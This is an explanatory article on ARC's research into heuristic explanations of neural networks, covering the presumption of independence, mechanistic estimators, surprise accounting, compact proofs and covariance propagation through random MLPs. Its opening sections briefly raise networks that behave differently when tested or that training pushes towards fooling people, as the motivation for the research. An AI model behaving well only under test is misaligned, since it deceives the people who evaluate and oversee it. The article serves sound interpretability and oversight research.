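# Using AI systems to find and check heuristic explanations of neural network behaviour

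## What a heuristic explanation of a neural network is

A heuristic explanation of a neural network is a step-by-step quantitative argument, weaker than a proof, that predicts the network's behaviour from the numbers inside it instead of from samples of its outputs. It offers an alternative to testing, which is how developers mostly judge a network. They run it on test inputs and expect about the same behaviour on inputs they did not try. This often works, but it works badly when the failure of interest is very rare, when the inputs met in use differ from those in the tests, or when the network behaves differently when it is being tested. Most of the formal work on heuristic explanations comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that tries to align machine learning systems with human interests.

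In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest neural network designs, the input is a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies this list by a matrix of numbers called weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A common choice of function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each entry of the new list is the activation of one neuron. The next layer does the same to this list with its own matrix, and the process repeats until the last layer gives the output. Training usually sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to them in the direction that lowers the error on example data.

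Anyone who has the weights can follow every step of this arithmetic and still not know why the network behaves as it does. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves a high share of maths problems drawn at random from a simple distribution, but nobody can predict that share by analysing how the model works, only measure it by running the model and counting the correct answers.

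A proof offers more than a count. It is a chain of valid deductions from the weights to a statement about the network's accuracy, and it covers every input, tried or not. But it is long, or its bound is loose, or both. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several proofs about its accuracy. The longest checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound. The most trivial established only that the accuracy was at least 0%. In between, shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that this trade-off rules out proofs for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst that any part of the network might do to any other, even where the interaction has nothing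 to do with the behaviour being explained, and these allowances add up.

The usual alternative is a description in words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, trace a behaviour to particular neurons and say what those neurons do. For instance, one neuron in an image classifier responds to curves and feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. People can read such a description and build on it, but it usually covers only part of the network, produces no number, and relies on assumptions that nobody has checked. For example, researchers assume that no other neuron cancels the curve detector's contribution, because nobody has pointed one out. Alignment Research Center observes that this reasoning is already an informal heuristic argument.

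A heuristic explanation makes this kind of assumption explicit and calculates with it. The default assumption is that the network has no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, so the result is a best guess with no guarantee, and a later discovery can overturn it. The advantage is that whoever writes the explanation can approximate the difficult interactions instead of bounding them. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation of the same small transformer, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds did, though this was only one model, simple enough to compute the answer by brute force.

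People don't have to be able to read a heuristic explanation. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes an explanation as an object in a formal language, which may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm takes in the explanation and returns a number. Mathematics now has a similar case. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with the AI model Claude in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of code, and computers checked it. Unlike a proof checker, which certifies its conclusion, the algorithm that uses a heuristic explanation only makes a good guess. Because people don't need to read explanations, machines can also search for them. If an explanation is a long list of adjustable numbers and a program can score it,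 gradient descent can look for better explanations, much as it found the network's weights.

### The presumption of independence

The main default assumption is the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how the two are related, you estimate the probability of both as the product, P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if you later notice a connection. Similarly, for quantities X and Y, you estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y.

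If two neurons each fire on half of all inputs, and a third fires exactly when both do, the default guess is that the third fires on a quarter of inputs. The guess rises to a half if someone notices that the first two neurons compute the same thing, and drops to zero if one turns out to be the negation of the other.

Christiano and colleagues borrow their main example from the mathematician Terence Tao. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by two. Known corrections raise this by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is odd whenever x is, which doubles its chance of being prime. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts just as many pairs, and infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only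 such pair is 2 and 3. The probability given by a heuristic argument therefore accounts for chance but not for the risk that someone has overlooked a connection.

Another of their examples is closer to a neural network. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function, a long circuit of simple operations that outputs 256 bits. Nobody could try all 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any of them makes every output bit zero. But one can estimate the chance by going through the circuit step by step and treating the inputs to each operation as independent. Under this assumption, each output bit is zero half the time, so each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros. The chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does so is then about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

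To let a machine carry out such reasoning, Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, written here as G(X | explanation). This is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity X and an explanation, and returns a best guess at X. They contrast it with a proof checker, which takes a statement and a supposed proof and returns "true", "false" or "no verdict". An estimator always returns a number, even with no explanation. It also has to accept several explanations at once, since one person may find a reason to raise the estimate and another a reason to lower it.

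Designing a sensible estimator is hard. For example, guessing the midpoint between the best proven upper and lower bounds gives inconsistent estimates. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more about them. The midpoint guess is then 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so the four guesses add up to 2, although the quantities themselves always add up to 1. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including that its guesses add up correctly and that irrelevant arguments do not change them, but it reports no known estimator with all six. It also says that a valid argument may not always improve the estimate, because pointing out only one of two effects that cancel each other can make a good guess worse.

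### What "mechanistic" means: an example with prime factors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its estimators to be mechanistic, but it has no formal definition of the word. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by ARC researcher Mike Winer, gives a working definition, which is that a mechanistic estimate must not assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Winer illustrates this with the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 10 = 2 × 5 has two and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. The Liouville function λ is +1 for numbers with an even count and −1 for the others. If S is the average of λ over all 2³⁰ numbers, the share is (1 + S)/2.

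Sampling estimates S by picking m numbers at random, adding up their λ values and dividing by m. The mechanistic estimator assumes by default that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values at different numbers are unrelated, so its initial estimate of S is zero. Computing λ for one number replaces one zero in a sum of 2³⁰ terms with +1 or −1, and doesn't change the guess for any other number. After m numbers, the mechanistic estimate is the sum of their λ values divided by 2³⁰ rather than by m.

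Suppose m is 1,000 and 520 of the numbers have an even count, so the λ values add up to 40. Sampling gives S = 40/1,000 and a share of 52%. The mechanistic estimate is S = 40/2³⁰ and a share of 50.000002%. The estimates differ because sampling assumes the same small surplus continues across the billion or so unexamined numbers, while the mechanistic estimate assumes the λ values of those numbers add up to zero.

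The mechanistic answer is much more accurate here. Donovan Johnson calculated that the running sum of λ is negative at 2³⁰ and never falls below −3,458,310 up to 10¹³ (recorded in an entry that Weisstein (2003) contributed to an online encyclopedia of integer sequences). The true share is therefore between 49.8% and 50%. The mechanistic estimate of S is off by at most about 0.003, while a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03.

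Both defaults have good support here. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the statement that λ averages out to zero in the long run. Winer listed the independence assumption as unproven but as a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis, which now has a proof. More exactly, *A Variant of Liouville's Lambda Function* cites Edmund Landau's theorem that the hypothesis is equivalent to the running sum of λ growing hardly faster than √n, about as fast as a tally of fair coin flips. This is weaker than full independence, but it is the part that matters for S.

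The same estimator does badly when its default assumptions are bad. Suppose the question covers only perfect squares, of which there are 32,768 up to 2³⁰. Every prime factor of a square occurs an even number of times, so λ is always +1. Sampling therefore gives the correct answer, 100%. The mechanistic estimator checks 1,000 squares, treats the rest as coin flips, and gives 51.5%. Supplying the one-line argument about even repetition as an extra input is enough to correct this estimate. ARC calls an explanation used this way "advice".

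ARC accepts this kind of loss on purpose. *Competing with sampling* gives a parallel case, a network that takes n-bit inputs. A simple argument predicts an average output of 0, yet the output is 1 on each of a hundred inputs checked. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, and it may become 1 only when an explanation shows why the output is always 1. This caution makes sense because a network that behaves well only under test would also pass a hundred tests. Training has pushed the weights hard towards looking good, as Winer points out, and perhaps towards fooling people. Even without such pressure, a pattern can hold in many cases and then fail. A conjecture that goes back to George Pólya in 1919 held that the running sum of λ never rises above zero from 2 onwards. The smallest counterexample is 906,150,257, according to OEIS's *Liouville's function L(n) = partial sums of A008836*.

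The rule also applies to parts of a network. If two neurons fire together on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator is not allowed to assume that they do so in general. It may still choose at random which inputs to examine closely, because choosing them at random implies nothing about the other inputs.

### The no-coincidence principle

For the perfect squares, the missing reason was easy to find. ARC's approach depends on there being such a reason whenever a default estimate fails badly. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who calls it the no-coincidence principle in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023). The principle is that any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason behind it. Gowers uses it to explain why mathematicians generally believe that the digits of π are evenly spread. When he wrote, they could not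 even rule out that every digit is 0 or 1 from some point on. But a bias would need a reason, and the 62.8 trillion digits computed show no sign of bias. By contrast, the number e^(π√163) is less than a millionth of a millionth away from a whole number for a known reason. It is the sum of a series that starts with 640,320³ and 744, and the remaining terms are tiny.

Gowers bases the principle on experience, and it is too vague to test. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version about reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit is surprising if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. A truly random mapping of this kind has this property with probability about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.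 The conjecture is that some fast checking algorithm accepts every surprising circuit when given suitable advice of moderate length, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept. With 100% in place of 99%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a famous claim in complexity theory. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to give up its belief that networks are explainable.

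An explanation may exist but be hard to find. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than finding the phenomenon was.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that the goal is well defined. He argues that a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because its training data do, and that there is nothing further to explain. But if an explanation may accept that as a brute fact, it is unclear why it may not also accept that the model always behaves nicely when asked to. Christiano conceded in a 2026 reply that ARC had once meant to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as the value of a queen in chess. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to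 take as given only facts about where the inputs come from, preferably simple ones. By that standard, an estimator should predict how much losing its queen hurts a chess program against a given opponent, and do so more accurately than playing out the games. The reply makes it clearer than before what ARC thinks an explanation may take as given, but it also sets a more ambitious target.

### From the 2022 paper to the 2026 agenda

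The 2022 paper posed the search for a good estimator as an open problem in mathematics and discussed machine learning only in an appendix. By 2024 ARC was presenting heuristic explanations as a replacement for proofs about networks, and had proposed surprise accounting, a way to score them in bits. In 2025 it narrowed its aim to a measurable one, predicting a network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. It called the conjecture that this is always possible the matching sampling principle. ARC revised the plan again in 2026, when Christiano returned as executive director. The estimator is now written G_m(X | explanation), where m limits how much computation it can use. For a network with random weights, the explanation can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes to build up a single explanation of roughly a trillion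 numbers while the network trains, which would be enough to answer typical questions about it. The least settled part of the plan is how to recognise the structure in a trained network and write it down. Winer calls many of the ideas there half-baked, and says that ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

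## How to score an explanation so that a machine can search for one

An automatic search for explanations needs a numerical score for how good an explanation is, just as training needs a measure of the network's error. Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the plan. Researchers design the score, and an algorithm then searches for the explanation that scores best while the network trains. Nobody reads the result, so the score has to rule out bad explanations by itself. For example, an explanation should not score well by listing every output of the network or by stating the answer to the question.

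Matolcsi doubts that a score can direct the search's limited compute to the right things. Suppose a language model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An explanation that connects the two facts looks better than one that lists them separately, but a score that rewards the connection could make the search rederive Newton's theory, which the model hasn't learned, and run out of compute before it reaches anything related to deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that the explanation only has to cover the structure that training put into the network. The estimator works out unstructured details when it needs them, by spending more compute. This narrows the problem, but researchers still need a way to measure how much of the structure an explanation captures.

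### Surprise accounting

ARC's proposal from 2024 measures surprise in bits. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling one fair coin flip carries one bit, and calling ten in a row carries ten. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

and lower is better. The first term counts how often something in the explanation happens to hold for no stated reason. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is for someone who accepts the explanation.

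The Alignment Research Center uses a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates as an example. The circuit's top and bottom halves take the same eight input bits, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| A list of all 256 outputs | 256 | 0 | 256 |
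| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is like a coin flip that came out right, and adds one bit to the total. Checking every input doesn't lower the total, because each entry in the list is a separate coincidence. Noticing the OR gate reduces each TRUE to 0.415 bits, because an OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs.

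Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two passes through a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. This makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. Finally, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR. The bottom half is therefore the exact negation of the top half, so the circuit computes "x or not x", which is always true.

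The NOT-gate pattern is a large part of the full explanation, but by itself it adds 15 bits to the total surprise and removes 15.08, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits. A search that only accepts changes that lower the total would have almost nothing to guide it at that step, even in this circuit of just 15 AND and OR gates. ARC planned to write a generic explanation with adjustable parameters, such as "same" or "different" for each pair of gate inputs, and use gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. It expected to do this in parallel with training, so that the score could take account of how training had selected the network.

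If the total surprise equals the amount of selection that produced the behaviour, the search can stop, because there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In this example, the circuit's designer chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it, so there was no further structure to find. Similarly, if a network has memorised a set of facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another one has lower total surprise.

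Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, to choose between models of a dataset. But given these 256 outputs, a method for choosing models would pick a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting instead scores explanations of why this particular circuit always outputs TRUE.

Nobody has yet made the score fully formal. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumed that each gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would count as four bits. When a reader raised this, ARC agreed that its choice of comparison class (the set of alternatives) was somewhat arbitrary and an obstacle to a formal definition. It is even less clear what the comparison class should be for a trained network.

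Scoring an explanation also requires a known behaviour to explain, but nobody can list all the outputs of a large network. The Alignment Research Center suggests establishing the behaviour by sampling. For example, samples might show that a network does some bad thing in fewer than one in a million runs. The machine then searches for the best explanation of that fact, which gives a separate estimate of how likely the bad thing is. This estimate could be much lower than one in a million, which the samples alone could not show.

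### Proof length and tightness of the bound

A proof about a model's accuracy can be scored on its length and on how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured both on 151 small transformers. Each was trained from different random weights to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴ possible inputs (about 16.8 million), few enough to check them all, and the models were right on an average of 99.92% of them.

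The researchers first worked out how the models do this. Each model has a single attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each item in the input gets. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the head then copies it to the output. The researchers used this understanding to build 102 proof strategies. Each strategy consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its parameters, and a written argument that the bound holds whatever the parameters are. The record of the program's run completes the proof, so the number of arithmetic operations in the run is used to measure the proof's length.

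| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one technique for bounding errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and assumes the worst about their order. It is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is only 16 times shorter than the cubic one but loses another 25 points.

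The main reason is that worst-case allowances add up, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. For example, one part of the attention calculation depends on a number's position in the input, not its size. Setting this part to zero leaves the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%, but a short proof still has to allow for the largest error that part could cause.

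Later work used the two measures to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned its own explanation of a family of small networks, and earlier explanations of the same task, into proofs. It argues that the earlier ones don't fully account for what the networks do. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) similarly criticizes a study that described part of a small network by going through all its inputs. Such a description is as large as the part it describes, so it doesn't compress or explain it.

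A search needs a single score, but *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses two measures, the tightness of the bound for accuracy and the shortness of the proof for simplicity. It notes that there is a trade-off between them. A good explanation improves the trade-off, but this doesn't settle how many extra operations in the proof are worth adding to tighten the bound by one percentage point. Surprise accounting avoids the problem by measuring both accuracy and simplicity in bits.

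Another obstacle was that people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, a trained tool that reconstructs the activations in many layers of a network from one shared list of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and keeps a bound ε on the error of the reconstruction:

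ε(layer n) ≤ K × ε(layer n − 1) + new error at layer n

K is the largest factor by which layer n can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in every layer, an early error could grow by a factor of about 1,000 over ten layers. With current crosscoders, the bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model, and they are informative only within a single MLP layer.

One part of the new error is still useful as a score. It comes from several features acting on the same neuron, and gradient descent can reduce it directly. On a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, adding this term to the crosscoder's training raised the largest feature's share of a typical neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In one layer, a crosscoder trained this way kept 63% of its performance when the researchers removed all but the largest feature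 at each neuron, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. So gradient descent can make an explanation simpler by a measure that comes from a proof, even though the proof doesn't yet establish anything useful about the full model.

### Accuracy per unit of compute

Under the matching sampling principle, ARC scores an explanation's estimate by comparing it with sampling. If you average a network's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. For a circuit that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, the variance is about 0.25, so the typical error after 10,000 samples is 0.005, just small enough to tell 49% from 50%.

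In the Alignment Research Center's exact statement of the principle, a network with weights θ takes two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x, and the task is to estimate its average output over x for a given c. For every architecture, there should be an estimator G such that every choice of weights θ has an explanation, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, for which the following holds at every N:

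- G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network N times.
- The squared error of G, averaged over random contexts c, is at most 1/N times the variance of the output over x, also averaged over c.
- G is mechanistic.

ARC's first version had no context, and it failed because the explanation could just contain the answer. With a context, the same explanation has to work for too many questions to list the answers. But the error is only limited on average, so the estimator may still do badly on particular questions. Christiano allows for this in his reply to Matolcsi, where he says that if someone picks out a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need another n bits of advice to answer it.

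The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose that only ten input bits affect a circuit's output, and that its outputs on the 1,024 combinations of those bits are effectively random. Sampling with N = 512 has an expected squared error of about 0.0005. An estimator that checks 512 of the combinations and assumes that half of the rest give 1 has an error of about 0.0001, which is better but not dramatically so. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

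A method that matches plain sampling would also match cleverer kinds of sampling, because we can treat a clever sampling program as the network and its random coin flips as the input x, then apply the principle to that program. *Returning to ARC* makes the stronger conjecture that, as compute grows, mechanistic estimates always improve faster than the best empirical method.

A search needs a way to find a good explanation, as well as for one to exist. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation as the network learns. The algorithm may use at most a constant multiple of the training compute, and its accuracy is averaged over the randomness of training. If explaining took as much compute as training, the total would double, which ARC considers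 a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. In 2026 ARC restated the principle for random networks only, and made finding the structure of a trained network a separate part of its plan.

This score has two weaknesses. First, sampling itself meets the conditions on time and error, so only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic excludes it. A program can check time and error, but without a formal definition of "mechanistic", a person has to judge whether the estimator is really just sampling. Second, measuring the error requires a reference value, which for a large network usually comes from a very large sample. The score therefore works best on questions that sampling can already answer. For a failure too rare to show up in any sample, an accurate estimate and a bad one may look the same.

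### Conditions on the estimator

Another way to get good estimates is to specify the properties that any sensible estimator must have. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the next argument would predictably raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

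They illustrate this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. The task is to estimate their sum. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, and the estimate is 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations it reaches the true value, 78. But before seeing a calculation, the estimator has no reason to expect a change in either direction. In symbols,

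G(G(Y | more arguments) | fewer arguments) = G(Y | fewer arguments)

where the larger set of arguments contains the smaller one. This resembles the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, which says that your best guess at your own future best guess is your current one.

The condition is hard to use as a test. An estimator could pass by recognising questions about its own output and returning its current estimate, without being sensible in any other way. Even the simplest case involves the estimator's own code, so the condition also gives little guidance on how the estimator should handle simple inputs.

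Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition they call accuracy, which replaces the estimator's estimate of its own error with an average over many similar problems. Let X be an easily computed predictor of Y. The estimator is accurate with respect to X if the average of (Y − G(Y)) × X is zero, which means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not improve it. A good estimator should combine several simple estimates of the same quantity into one that is accurate with respect to each.

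One test case was the average product of n normally distributed variables that may be correlated. The exact answer is a sum over all pairings, which are the ways to split the variables into pairs. For 20 variables there are about 655 million pairings, so a practical argument adds up only some of them. The obvious way to combine two such arguments is linear regression, but this requires knowing how many pairings they share. Counting the shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. Sampling gives an approximate answer, but the sampling method analysed can take exponentially long when the two arguments overlap almost completely.

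The other test was the permanent of a matrix, which is like the determinant but with all terms added. Three simple estimates of it use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Combining them by regression is accurate, but it sometimes gives a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. A more natural combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the whole-matrix estimate, but it fails the accuracy condition. It can still come close in individual cases. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5, and the combination gives 10.08, while the true value is 10.

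The researchers rejected accuracy as a condition, partly because it ruled out a sensible estimate. Their main objection was that the choice of which "similar problems" to average over seems arbitrary. They have not found a replacement that satisfies them. An earlier method for Boolean circuits meets two of the older conditions, that estimates add up correctly and agree with known proofs, but uninformative arguments change its estimates. Even a complete set of conditions would only identify sensible estimators, not rank explanations, so a search would still need a score.

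### Cherry-picked explanations

A search can also make an estimate too high or too low by selecting which true facts an explanation mentions. In the earlier example, the mechanistic estimator starts from 50% for the share of whole numbers up to 2³⁰ with an even number of prime factors. About half a billion of these numbers have an even count. An explanation that listed exactly those numbers would push the estimate to about 75%.

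A proved bound holds whichever facts the proof uses, so leaving facts out can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. Heuristic explanations lack this protection, so a selective choice of facts can lead them to a false conclusion.

Surprise accounting helps to some extent. It counts every computation in the explanation, so the list of half a billion numbers would add about half a billion bits to the total surprise. Christiano and colleagues note that this steers the search towards short arguments, but that a cherry-picked argument can still mislead the estimator. Even a short argument can give a wrong estimate, for example if it includes only one of two effects that cancel out. If the true value is known, the wrong estimate makes that value more surprising, which worsens the score. But if nobody has observed the behaviour, as with a very rare failure, there is no known value to reveal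 the mistake.

The matching sampling principle offers a different kind of protection, because an explanation has a limited length and has to work for random questions, so one that distorts many answers will raise the average error. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't require the estimator to check whether an explanation is true, because some useful facts have no short proof. For example, if training tried many networks and kept one with an unusually high output, an algorithm that tracked the process can record this fact, but the estimator has to accept it without checking it. Requiring explanations that the estimator can check would multiply its allowed running time by the number of weights, which is in the billions or trillions for a large network. ARC doesn't expect that to be practical, so the protection depends on the method that produces the explanations being reliable on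 average.

An opponent could also supply the facts the first explanation left out. The estimator would then have to combine the two arguments sensibly, which is hard, as the examples of the permanent and the normal variables show.

### Which scores are usable now

Surprise accounting has been worked out completely only for a small circuit, with bit counts that a person chose. Proof length and tightness are easier to compute. Gross and colleagues checked their approach on 604 models beyond the original 151, with inputs of different lengths. But all of these models are small, and for larger ones the automatic version gives useful bounds only within single layers.

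Accuracy per unit of compute is the most practical score for an automatic search, as long as the reference value is known. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that ARC's methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors, on two families of random problems. The first is estimating how often a random point satisfies a set of random linear inequalities, and the second is estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has. The methods are further behind on one kind of random permanent. ARC has also launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its estimates for random MLPs. All these problems are random and the explanation is empty, so the results measure how good the estimator is but don't yet show that the score can identify a good explanation of a trained network.

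## Predicting a random network's average output from its weights

An automatic search for better estimators needs a working method to start from. ARC's researchers designed one themselves for MLPs with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method, which doesn't run the network on any inputs, estimates the average output of wide networks more accurately than sampling does with the same amount of computation.

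The network has n inputs, n outputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is the network's width. Each weight is drawn at random from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training. The hidden neurons apply the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate the average of each output over all possible inputs, given the weights.

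The estimate has to be right for one particular set of weights. Averaged over all possible weights, every output would be zero, because the last matrix is just as likely to have all its signs reversed. But a single network usually has a nonzero average output, which depends on all of its weights. A network of width 256 with four hidden layers has about 330,000 weights.

### Passing means and covariances through the layers

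The method is a form of cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022 for circuits made of additions and multiplications. It never follows an individual input. Instead, it keeps a summary of how the values in one layer vary across all inputs, and uses this to calculate the summary for the next layer. In a simple version, the summary consists of the mean of each neuron and the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and zero if they are independent. The steps are as follows:

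1. Start with the inputs. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all covariances between different inputs are 0.
2. Multiply by the weights. Each neuron now holds a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so its mean is the same weighted sum of their means. If W is the weight matrix and Σ is the table of covariances, the new table is WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply the ReLU. Treat each neuron's value as normal, with mean μ and variance σ². Its mean after the ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. A similar formula gives the new variance. For the covariance of two different neurons, multiply the old covariance by each neuron's probability of being positive, since a ReLU only lets positive values through.
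4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer. After the last matrix, the means are the estimate.

Much of this is older than ARC's work. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, trace the formula for the mean to 1999 and derive an exact series for the covariance. Step 3 uses only the first term of that series.

The main guess is in step 3, which treats the values entering a ReLU as normal, although they are not exactly normal. Christiano and colleagues justify the guess as an extension of the presumption of independence. Among all distributions with the same means and covariances, the normal one has the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest further assumptions. If the true distribution differs from it, there is no obvious reason to expect a difference in one direction over another. The guess has a stronger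 justification in wide random networks, because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms with random weights, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to normal.

### A two-neuron example

For example, a tiny network might have two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first matrix turns them into a = x₁ and b = 0.5x₁ + 0.866x₂, which each have mean 0 and variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. After the ReLU, the second matrix computes d = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). The output is ReLU(d), and the task is to estimate its average.

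The formula in step 3 gives an average of 1/√(2π) = 0.3989 for ReLU(a). The average of a² is 1, and half of this comes from positive values of a, so the average of ReLU(a)² is 0.5. The variance of ReLU(a) is therefore 0.5 − 1/(2π) = 0.3408. The same numbers hold for b, so d has mean 0.

If you ignore the correlation, the variance of d is twice 0.3408, or about 0.682, and its standard deviation is 0.8256. The average ReLU output for a normal variable with mean 0 is 0.3989 times the variable's standard deviation. The estimate is therefore 0.3989 × 0.8256 = 0.329.

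To take the correlation into account, you need the average of ReLU(a) × ReLU(b). A survey, *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), derives a formula for it, where λ is the correlation:

[λ(π − arccos λ) + √(1 − λ²)] / (2π)

For λ = 0.5, the mean of the product is 0.3045. Subtracting the product of the two means, 0.1592, gives a covariance of 0.1453. This reduces the variance of d to 0.682 − 2 × 0.1453 = 0.391, its standard deviation to 0.6253, and the estimate to 0.249.

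The true value is easy to calculate here because ReLU(d) equals the largest of a, b and 0, minus ReLU(b). For any three numbers, the three gaps between pairs add up to twice the distance from the smallest to the largest. Here the gaps are |a|, |b| and |a − b|. The variance of a − b is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, so each gap averages 2 × 0.3989 = 0.7979, and the distance from smallest to largest averages 1.197. Reversing the signs of both a and b does not change their joint distribution, so the largest number is on average as far above zero as the smallest is below it. The largest therefore averages half of 1.197, or 0.598. Subtracting 0.399, the average of ReLU(b), leaves 0.199.

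The second estimate used the exact mean and variance of d, so its whole error of 0.050 comes from treating d as normal. On a third of inputs, a and b are both negative, so both ReLUs give 0 and d is exactly 0. A normal variable is practically never exactly 0. Treating d as 0 on a third of inputs and as normal on the rest, with a variance of 0.587 there to keep the overall variance at 0.391, gives an estimate of 0.204. Missing the spike at zero therefore accounts for about nine tenths of the error.

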